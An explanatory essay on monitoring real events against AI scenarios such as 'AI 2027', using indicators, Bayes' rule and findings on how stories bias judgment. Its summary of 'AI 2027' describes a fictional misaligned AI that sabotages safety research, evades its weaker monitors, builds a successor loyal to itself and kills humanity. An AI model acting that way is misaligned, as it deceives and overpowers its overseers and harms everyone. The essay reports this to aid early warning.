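# Using written scenarios as baselines for early warning of dangerous AI developments

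## What it means to monitor events against a scenario

A scenario is a written account of how events could unfold, with causes, an order of steps and sometimes dates. Governments and companies have used scenarios since the middle of the twentieth century to think about futures unlike anything they had experienced. In recent years researchers have written scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), some of which describe a path to disaster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company from clumsy software agents in 2025 to a system that, in one of two endings, kills all humans.

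An observer can compare events as they happen with a written scenario and treat a run of matches as a warning. If the early steps occur roughly on time, whether to be alarmed depends first on what the scenario was meant to be and whether its sentences are exact enough to check. It also depends in part on how likely those steps were anyway.

### Terms

A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a certain date, such as a 30% chance that a leading AI company will confirm the theft of its model's weights before the end of 2027. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.) A scenario presents the theft as part of a story, including its causes and consequences, and usually gives no probability. Anyone can score the forecast once the date has passed, but judging how closely events matched the scenario takes interpretation.

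A scenario can serve as a monitoring baseline, a description fixed in advance that observers compare with later events. Fixing it in advance matters because a reader who looks for matching passages only after the events will probably find some.

An indicator is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would suggest a scenario is under way. An indication is actual evidence that the indicator has occurred. For example, if the indicator is the theft of a model's weights, a company's statement that intruders copied the file would be an indication, and an anonymous newspaper report would be a weaker one. The theft could also happen without anyone outside the company having evidence of it. An indicator that is a quantity also needs a threshold, the value at which a review or an action is due.

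### Origins of the practice

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began to write accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. No two nuclear powers had fought one, so he had no record to study. Kahn said scenarios supply "ersatz experience" instead, a phrase quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020).

Planners under Pierre Wack at the oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the early 1970s they wrote contrasting scenarios for the oil market, including one in which exporting countries held back supply and prices jumped. Shell's managers had therefore read about that possibility before the Arab embargo of October 1973. Wack aimed more to change what managers would notice than to predict the embargo.

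To tell which scenario is coming true, planners choose signposts, which are events identified beforehand that would point to one scenario over the others. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario group in the 1980s, taught choosing signposts as a regular step of the method. Military intelligence services had by then kept lists of warning indicators for decades. In 2020 the prediction researchers J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining signposts with probability forecasts. Axios reported their view that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. In the article's pandemic example, if skilled forecasters doubted that an effective vaccine could be distributed by the following spring, planners should prepare for the scenario in which the disruption lasts.

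AI scenarios draw quite directly on this work. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists recent Shell and RAND scenarios among the models for the AI scenarios it published, along with a single-storyline account of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

### Prediction, exploration and recommendation

Similar scenarios can have different purposes, and what it means for events to match a scenario depends on its purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that their scenario is not a recommendation. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. If events go another way, that counts against their picture of the world, as they said in advance.

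The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five contrasting exploratory scenarios for testing policy, with no estimate of how likely each one is. The office suggests early warning as one use for them. However, it expects the real future to mix elements of all five, or to pass from one into another, so hardly any single observation could rule out a scenario. Observers can use such a set to describe which way events are heading, but they would have to add probabilities and dates to get a warning from it.

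Exploratory work can still supply good material for indicators. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, each with a definition that someone could in principle check. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can speed up the entire research and development process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. Another parameter is whether the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations are public. Of the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types. The parameter definitions are close to being usable as indicators, but they still need dates.

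The third purpose is to recommend a course of action. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, released a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". The announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it as a call to slow everything down. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040.

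Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and a little of the new text, describes how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side may inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country cheating with the hidden ones would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That delay sets a rough limit on how long the plan may take. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human minds, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

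Plan A is a poor baseline for warnings. America makes only good decisions in it by design, while other countries behave as they plausibly would. Its authors think the outcome is plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker claim than expecting it. When events depart from the scenario, they show that governments have not adopted a proposal, which is true of most proposals. Events that match it are no better as warnings, since its authors would welcome developments such as a joint inspection regime for chips. Readers also cannot easily tell which details the authors want, which they merely expect, and which they included for realism.

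An observer could still monitor events against the story's opening, which Alexander notes follows a course much like that of *AI 2027*, and against its prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. The rest would serve as a checklist for whether governments are following the plan.

### The storyline and status of AI 2027

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. They impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary jobs. A fictional company called OpenBrain, which represents whichever American developer leads, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals Agent-2's weights. Agent-3, in March, is a better coder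 than any human. Agent-4, in September, is a better AI researcher than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than those its makers wrote down. Weaker AI monitors find signs that it is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower leaks the finding in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The story then has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials give that successor increasing authority until, according to the AI Futures Project's own summary, it releases a bioweapon that kills all humans. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and returns to systems whose written reasoning people can read.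 It ends up with a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials.

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the chapters up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, because they mostly extend straight trend lines in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. They call this part roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. This is inconvenient for monitoring because the steps an observer can check first come from the trend lines, while the theft, the sabotage and the takeover all occur in the less well-grounded part.

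The year in the title also needs careful interpretation. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, an invented forecast might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

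The gap between the dates in *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts confused many readers. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the Guardian and other newspapers made substantial errors about the group's dates. The gap also matters for monitoring, because events that fall somewhat behind the scenario match what the group thought more likely than not, while events that keep pace with it are ahead of the group's medians.

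### Turning a sentence into an indicator

Most sentences in a scenario are too vague to monitor as written. One of the better ones is in the chapter on early 2026, where OpenBrain is "making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". Suppose that on the day of publication, before later events can influence the wording, an observer tries to rewrite this sentence as something that can be monitored.

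An appendix by Kokotajlo and colleagues defines the phrase to mean that the company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The observable is therefore AI-driven acceleration, the factor by which AI's help speeds up AI progress, and its value is 1.5. It counts only progress from better algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, total progress runs about 1.25 times as fast.

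The definition also counts everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish. If coding took 40% of a project's duration and AI made the coding three times as fast, the project would still need 73% of its former time, an acceleration of 1.36. A company could report large gains in coding speed without reaching the acceleration the sentence describes. "OpenBrain" also needs to be translated into something like "the developer with the highest score on a named public index on 1 January 2026".

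An observer has to turn the date "early 2026" into a window, such as January to April 2026, because the next chapter begins mid-year. The sentence also describes the first in a series of milestones, and the later ones help the observer work out where a measurement fits if it comes early or late.

| Date in the story | Algorithmic progress, as a multiple of the pace without AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
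| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

The **data source** is the hardest part, because there is no version of the same company working without AI to compare against. A developer could produce the best evidence by randomly assigning research tasks to staff with and without AI and comparing how long they take. Someone would still have to infer the whole company's progress from results on single tasks. Staff surveys are easier to run, but they depend on people judging their own speed.

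Outsiders have to rely on substitute measures. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model at first used time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added revenue and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work. The scenario includes its own substitutes for early 2026, such as a score of 80% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. These are easy to look up, but they measure what a model can do, and a capable model may speed up research more or less than it does in the scenario. The observer should name one main source and one fallback, and say in advance which prevails if they disagree. Secrecy is also a problem because, in the scenario, the public falls further and further behind what the company has in-house.

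The sentence sets the threshold at 1.5, but any real estimate will have a margin of error. An estimate of 1.5 with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.0 leaves it unclear whether the true value has reached 1.5. A workable rule is to begin a review when the central estimate reaches 1.5 and to act when the whole range is above 1.5. Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

If the whole range lies below 1.5 when the window closes, the indicator has not occurred on time. The observer should also set a later date, perhaps the end of 2027, after which the prediction counts as wrong rather than late. If no developer publishes a usable measurement, the observer should record "unknown", even if the press reports that AI now writes most of a company's code.

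A forecast assigns no duties, so observers have to decide who will respond to a warning. They might arrange for a government institute that tests AI models to check the estimate within two weeks, and for a named official to decide on a specific measure within a month after that. The scenario can help in choosing the measure because it describes what happens next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's security can stop only low-priority attacks by capable groups, and its model weights are stolen about a year later. An audit of how the leading developer protects its weights would therefore be a sensible first response. The official who receives the warning needs the power to order that audit, since a company may not act on warnings alone. In the race ending, the safety team writes urgent memos and the company ignores them, as it ignored earlier ones.

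## What a match between events and a scenario tells an observer

A scenario with many steps almost never comes true in full. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. If each step that happens also has only an even chance of falling within the months the scenario gives, the chance that the whole scenario comes true on schedule falls to about 1 in 10,000. Yet readers often find a story more believable as it gains detail, an error that psychologists have studied in experiments.

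The steps in a real scenario usually aren't independent. If all ten depend on one thing, such as continued growth in computing power, they may mostly happen or fail together. The chance of the complete story could then be as high as 80%, but no higher, because a story is never more probable than its least probable step.

An observer who waits for events to match a scenario exactly is waiting for something improbable, even if the scenario is right about the danger. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) makes a related criticism of military planning, using Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

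A scenario that is wrong overall can still have the right mechanism, order of events or pace. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. That mechanism could be correct even if other events in the scenario, such as spies stealing a model, never happen. *AI 2027* also has AI surpass human coders before it surpasses human researchers. If that order holds, an observer who sees AI surpass coders knows to look for signs that it is surpassing researchers. If early steps match the scenario's pace, later ones may too, but this inference is less safe because the later steps may have different causes.

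### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change of belief that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

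The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one scenario is true than if its rivals are. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Jack Zlotnick's 1967 article about a CIA trial of Bayes' rule, explains it with poker chips. One box holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and another holds the reverse. A gambler who doesn't know which box is on the table draws a red chip. The ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the mostly red box. The gambler puts each chip back and keeps drawing. Each blue chip cancels one red chip but doesn't rule out the mostly red box. After 20 draws with 12 red and 8 blue, the odds in its favour are better than 5 to 1, and after 100 draws with 56 red they are well over 100 to 1.

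Failed steps in a scenario also shift the odds between forecasters. Suppose someone writes a ten-step scenario and gives each step an 80% chance, while a rival gives each step 50%. Each step that happens multiplies the odds in the writer's favour by 1.6, and each step that fails multiplies them by 0.4. If eight steps happen and two fail, the odds rise almost sevenfold, even though the scenario as written is false. If six happen and four fail, the odds fall by more than half.

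The CIA trial replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The analysts started at odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then adjusted the odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence from January 1962 on. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, which agreed with the official estimate published that month. By the end of the first week of October they were even. Most single items changed the odds only slightly. Some hints of new Cuban capabilities, for example, got a ratio of 1.5. Because the sources were shaky, Zlotnick gave them a reliability of 0.5, which in his formula reduces the ratio to about 1.2.

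The analysts of 1967 knew how the crisis had ended, so the replay is weak evidence that the method would have worked at the time. It is more useful for showing that the odds had moved a long way while still favouring "no missiles". Zlotnick thought an analyst might do best to report how far the odds had shifted, because there were so few distinct pieces of evidence and the starting odds were so debatable.

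### Diagnostic value

Many of the events that would lead up to a dangerous outcome would also lead up to a harmless one. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, calls evidence "diagnostic" if it changes the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. His example is a high temperature, which helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. In Bayes' terms, an event that is equally probable under every scenario has a likelihood ratio of 1, so observing it doesn't change the odds between the scenarios.

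Heuer's procedure for finding diagnostic evidence, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, starts with a table that has the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then looks down the columns and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer argues that counting the evidence in favour is a poor guide because anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

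Near-term events that match *AI 2027* may also match its best-known rival, which makes it hard for an observer to tell which of the two they support. That rival is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by people from both sides, describes a failed two-day attempt to find strong disagreements between them about the near future. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) within a few years. Both also thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still botch an errand such as booking a flight.

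In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI. The team expects the loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

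The comparison should also include a slower possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD considers all four plausible, including the slowest, in which AI capabilities stay largely unchanged. The table below compares three hypotheses, with invented probabilities for each observation.

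| Observation | Rapid self-improvement | Normal technology | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on most 2025 benchmarks by 2028 | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| AI makes algorithmic progress at least three times as fast by 2028 | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| AI agents still often botch ordinary errands in 2029 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

On these numbers, success on the benchmarks favours rapid self-improvement over stalled progress by about 3 to 1, but over normal technology by only 1.06 to 1. For the acceleration of research, the corresponding ratios are 30 to 1 and 6 to 1, so an observer with limited time should measure the acceleration, even though benchmark scores are much easier to get. *AI 2027* treats tests built from AI research tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research, so it would probably put the benchmark ratio somewhat higher for those tests.

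The acceleration row is also easy to misread. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that handing more AI research to AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. The speed of the results is therefore a better sign of acceleration than the share of the work that AI does.

The likelihood ratio for a given kind of evidence can shrink as events unfold. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes a large country moving troops towards a small neighbour's border. Early on, an analyst might judge this twice as probable if war is coming as if it is not. After weeks of threats and military alerts, however, the only believable alternative to invasion is that the large country is bullying its neighbour, which would also involve moving troops. The ratio falls to about 1 when the crisis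 is at its worst. Something similar could happen with AI. Each year of fast progress makes the stalled scenario less believable, and supporters of the main remaining rival also expect high test scores, so those scores would do less to distinguish the scenarios.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a dangerous development is under way at 5%. The observer's warning system goes off in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 are dangerous, and 40 of those set off a warning. The 950 harmless cases set off another 95. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct.

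Catching more real cases would hardly make the system's warnings more accurate, since only 34% of them would be correct even if it caught every case. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 81% of them correct. When a danger is rare, most of the work in designing indicators should go into finding events that seldom happen unless the danger is present.

A warning that is right 30% of the time may still be worth acting on. It raises the probability of danger sixfold, from 5% to 30%, and a measure that would prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would cost more than about 3.4 times as much as the measure. A security audit of the leading developer would easily meet that test, while a long halt to all AI development would need a much closer look at the costs. If the system gives no warning, the probability of danger falls from 5% to about 1%.

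### Several matches with one cause

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several matches only if the matches are independent given each hypothesis. If an observer starts from a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and sees three such matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%. But if all three matches come from a single cause, such as a boom in AI spending that raises test scores, company revenue and the number of new data centres, the observer has in effect seen only the boom. The odds then become 3 to 19, or about 14%.

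Most real cases fall between fully dependent matches and independent ones. To place a case, the observer can take the first match as given and estimate how probable the second is under each hypothesis. If the second is 90% probable under the dangerous scenario and 75% probable under its rival, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. If the third match has the same ratio, the probability of the dangerous scenario comes to about 19%, far closer to the 14% for fully dependent matches than to the 59% for independent ones.

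Under the CIA team's rule, Zlotnick counted several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence, and did the same with successive photographs of one missile site under construction. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Even if each report had a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, multiplying the ratios for 200 reports as if they were independent would have raised the odds more than 17,000-fold. But combining evidence leaves few items to work with, so the result still depends mostly on the starting odds, which may be little better than a guess.

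### How vague wording and flexible grading create matches

The *AI 2027* sentence about algorithmic progress running 50% faster is a fairly demanding indicator if the observer keeps to its definition. Suppose it has a 60% chance of coming true in its window if the scenario is broadly right and a 20% chance otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If a grader reads it loosely, as "AI is helping companies do AI research", the chances might rise to 99% and 95%, and the ratio would fall to 1.04. A scorecard would record a match under either reading, but the loose match would provide almost no evidence for the scenario.

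A grader who selects passages after the events and reports only the striking matches can make any long text look prophetic. If a scenario has 20 checkable passages, and each has an independent 10% chance of resembling some news story by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is 88%. The grader should fix the list of passages beforehand, score every passage on it, and record how probable the events in each passage were under a rival account.

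What people already believe also affects which reports they accept. Zlotnick points out that analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba had a reason to distrust refugees who said they had seen them. With AI the error could go either way, since someone who believes a scenario may accept an anonymous report of stolen model weights that a sceptic would dismiss. It helps if the person who judges whether an event occurred doesn't know which scenario it would support, although this may be hard to arrange with a text as famous as *AI 2027*.

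Most older AI predictions were too vague to grade. Sarma and colleagues describe them as largely informal, with imprecise targets and nobody keeping track of them. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

### Steps that come late, out of order, by another route or not at all

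A late event is mainly evidence that the scenario's dates are wrong. If a step that the author expected to take 12 months takes 18, progress has run at two-thirds of the depicted speed, a pace multiplier of 0.67, and the observer should stretch the later dates accordingly. (The AI Futures Project has calculated such a number for *AI 2027*.) The observer's belief in the danger should also fall, but by less. Suppose a step had a 60% chance of happening by its deadline if the scenario's mechanism is real and a 10% chance if it is not. When the deadline passes without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, and a 5% belief in the danger drops to about 2.3%. If the step then happens six months later, belief can recover or even rise above 5%, because the event is still more probable with the mechanism than without it. Repeated delays are more serious, because together they match what someone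 who expected slow progress would have predicted.

A change in the order of events matters if the scenario's earlier event was supposed to cause the later one. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research before superintelligence appears because the speed-up produces superintelligence. If a company built superintelligence without an earlier speed-up, *AI 2027* would have been wrong about the mechanism, and the danger would have arrived without its main warning sign. An observer who saw this should lose confidence in the indicators and become more worried. The theft of Agent-2's weights also comes before Agent-3 in the story, but OpenBrain doesn't need the theft to build Agent-3, so the reverse order would mean very little.

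Different events can also lead to the same outcome. The theft matters to the plot because it keeps China close behind, which makes the committee reluctant to stop. If a Chinese developer caught up through its own research, the theft indicator would stay at "not occurred" while the pressure to race was just as strong. The observer's belief in a dangerous race should then hold steady or rise. The observer should replace the theft with a more general indicator, such as the number of months between the leading American and Chinese models.

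What an observer can conclude from a step that never appears depends on whether they would have seen it if it had happened. Heuer recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark, and suggests that the preparations an enemy has not made may be more significant than those it has. He also warns against reading too much into missing evidence. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer argues that India would have hidden its preparations if it were planning a test, so analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any.

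The absence of a warning sign is weaker evidence of safety when the sign is easy to hide. Suppose a step is certain to happen in the dangerous scenario, a false report of it would appear 5% of the time in the harmless one, and observers start with a 5% belief in the danger. If they would notice the real step 90% of the time, seeing nothing lowers that belief to about 0.6%. If the company would hide the step so well that they would notice it only 20% of the time, seeing nothing lowers the belief only to 4.2%. Acceleration and sabotage inside a secretive AI company are closer to the hidden case, so a year without visible signs of them should reassure outsiders less than it might seem to.

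### Why events depart from the text

Scenario authors have to leave out nearly everything. A scenario about AI may contain no recession, earthquake, court ruling or resignation, but any of these could change the course of events. Each may be improbable, but there are many of them. If 20 omitted events each have an independent 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is 64%.

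The people in a scenario also respond to one another, so one different choice changes the situation the next person faces. In *AI 2027*, a single changed vote would have left the committee tied over whether to keep using Agent-4. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 different histories. Narayanan told the Limitless Podcast that human agency and policy affect the outcome so much that picking one scenario amounts to sampling from a very broad range of futures. This is a good reason to expect any particular ending to be wrong, but a weaker reason to doubt the parts that many of the histories share, such as a period in which AI research speeds up.

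A scenario's readers can influence the events it describes. Marcus notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027, so the scenario reached a member of the administration whose decisions it depicts. Readers can make a forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power that the chip industry adopted as a roadmap. Firms then worked to stay on the curve for fear of falling behind. Readers can also prevent what they have read about, which is usually the aim of a warning.

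A successful warning prevents the scenario it describes. *Born to warn*, from KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence, describes the consequences for intelligence services. If a warning prevents a threat, the threat may seem never to have existed and the countermeasures may seem wasteful. The service then loses credibility and becomes more cautious about warning again, and decision-makers respond more slowly the next time it does.

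Warnings don't always prevent the events they predict. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies predicted the invasion and its timing, and the director of the CIA went to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The invasion went ahead, and The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* argues that the policy response never matched the warning. When a predicted event doesn't happen, an observer therefore needs evidence that someone acted on the public warning before concluding that it prevented the event.

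How much a failed prediction should lower an observer's confidence in a threat depends on whether anyone acted on the warning. Suppose that after a warning, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is real. A real threat would have a 50% chance of doing its damage within a year if nobody acted, and a 10% chance if governments took strong countermeasures. After a year without damage, the observer's estimate should fall to about 18% if there were no countermeasures, but only to about 28% if there were, because countermeasures make a quiet year likely even if the threat is real.

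An event that matches a scenario may also be a reaction that makes the scenario's outcome less likely. During 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union several times against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick argues that these statements were a possible cause of Soviet policy rather than a product of it, and that Kennedy hoped they would make the shipments less likely. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically would miss this and raise the odds of missiles, because presidents give such warnings more often when missiles are coming. Zlotnick advises imagining even odds before the statement, judging directly what the odds would be after it, and using the result as the likelihood ratio. An emergency government meeting about a misaligned AI system should be judged the same way, because it would match the plot of *AI 2027* but might also prevent the ending.

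### Whether this makes scenarios unfalsifiable

Together, these allowances seem to let a defender keep believing a scenario whatever happens. If a step is late, the author adjusts the dates. If it comes about another way, the danger remains, and if it never comes, perhaps the company is hiding it or a warning prevented it. Intelligence analysts are familiar with this complaint, and Zlotnick mentions the charge that they act like oracles whose prophecies cover every outcome. He answers that analysts should state probabilities, because overstating what they know would be worse.

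An author who spreads 100% over several branches can raise the probability of one only by lowering another, so whichever outcome occurs, the author loses points for the probability placed on the others. Authors also need to write down beforehand the excuses they might make if events don't match the scenario. Heuer's procedure ends with this step, in which analysts name in advance the observations that would change their minds, because this makes those observations harder to explain away when they arrive.

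A scenario's author should record its branch points and the conditional claims that follow from them. An author might write, "If AI makes algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast at some company, and no government restricts the work, I give a 70% chance that the company has superintelligence within a year." If research never reaches that speed, the claim is void and the author gets no credit for it. If it does and the year ends without superintelligence, the author must become less confident in the mechanism. The author should also list in advance which measures would count as preventing the outcome, such as a legal limit on training or a halt that inspectors can confirm, and not claim prevention if none of them happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because they let decision-makers see how a choice would change the outcome.

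Some researchers have begun to look for indicators that distinguish one scenario from another. *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, from January 2025, describes a slow scenario and a fast one, then derives indicators meant to separate them. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 22 transcripts include milestones or evidence that would considerably change the researcher's view. Coding ability came up most often, eight times, and one participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code, all correct. Gains in researchers' productivity came up three times, and one participant named a tenfold gain. Coding ability is probably the less diagnostic of the two, since AI could be excellent at coding while other obstacles still held research back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes running simulations of AI progress to find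 the thresholds at which different scenarios diverge, which might improve on individual judgment if the models behind the simulations are good.

The objection still has some force, because a conditional claim can't be tested until its condition is met, and the condition may be met in secret. The final claim in the race ending is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and waiting to see whether that is true would be too dangerous. Observers can check the earlier steps and look for signs of misalignment in weaker systems, but they still have to rely on argument to judge whether the ending would follow.

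## Experiments on how scenarios change judgment

Bayes' rule requires probabilities, and for most AI developments people have to estimate them by judgment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how reading or imagining a detailed story changes probability judgments. People usually come to think the story's events are more likely, even when they are professionals, although some kinds of scenario work make people more careful.

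### Detail that makes a story more believable

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, but people often judge them to be. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

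The same thing happened with 245 students. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average answer was 3.1%.

Different people answered the two versions, so part of the gap may be reasonable. Forecasters who read about Poland learned of a route to the crisis that the others may not have thought of, which is a good reason to raise an estimate. That can't explain the results of experiments in which the same people saw both versions. When 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice, 85% said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Expertise didn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank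 a patient's possible symptoms by probability, and on average 91% of the answers ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

The motives that scenario authors supply have a similar effect. In another experiment, 171 students read about a smuggler under police investigation. Of those who considered the statement that the smuggler had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more probable than drug addiction. When the statement added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police, 50% did. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 partly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. That reason makes the vote easier to believe, but a vote to continue for that reason is no more probable than a vote to continue for any reason.

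People make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When students were asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100, and only 11% when they first estimated how many were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that this kind of wording can make such biases disappear, and Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The error did not fully disappear among these students, but an observer can easily use the same method. They can ask in how many of 100 possible futures a company's model weights are stolen by a given date, and then in how many of those the thief also catches up.

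Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities. Besides the conjunction error, they pointed out that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps. An equally probable outcome that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely, is harder to tell as a story. A reader of one AI scenario may therefore overestimate the chance of the disaster it describes and underestimate the overall chance of disaster.

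### Imagining an outcome and listing its cases

Imagining an event can change people's estimates of its likelihood even if they haven't read a story about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine watching either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter win. Those who imagined a Ford victory afterwards thought it more likely than those who imagined a Carter victory did. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining can change behaviour too. They asked some homeowners in Arizona to imagine using cable television and gave others the same selling points as plain information. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

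Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students tried to picture having an invented disease. This made the disease seem likelier when its symptoms were concrete, such as muscle aches, but less likely when they were vague and hard to picture. The theft of model weights is easy to picture, while a gradual shift in an AI system's goals is not, so readers may overrate the first danger relative to the second.

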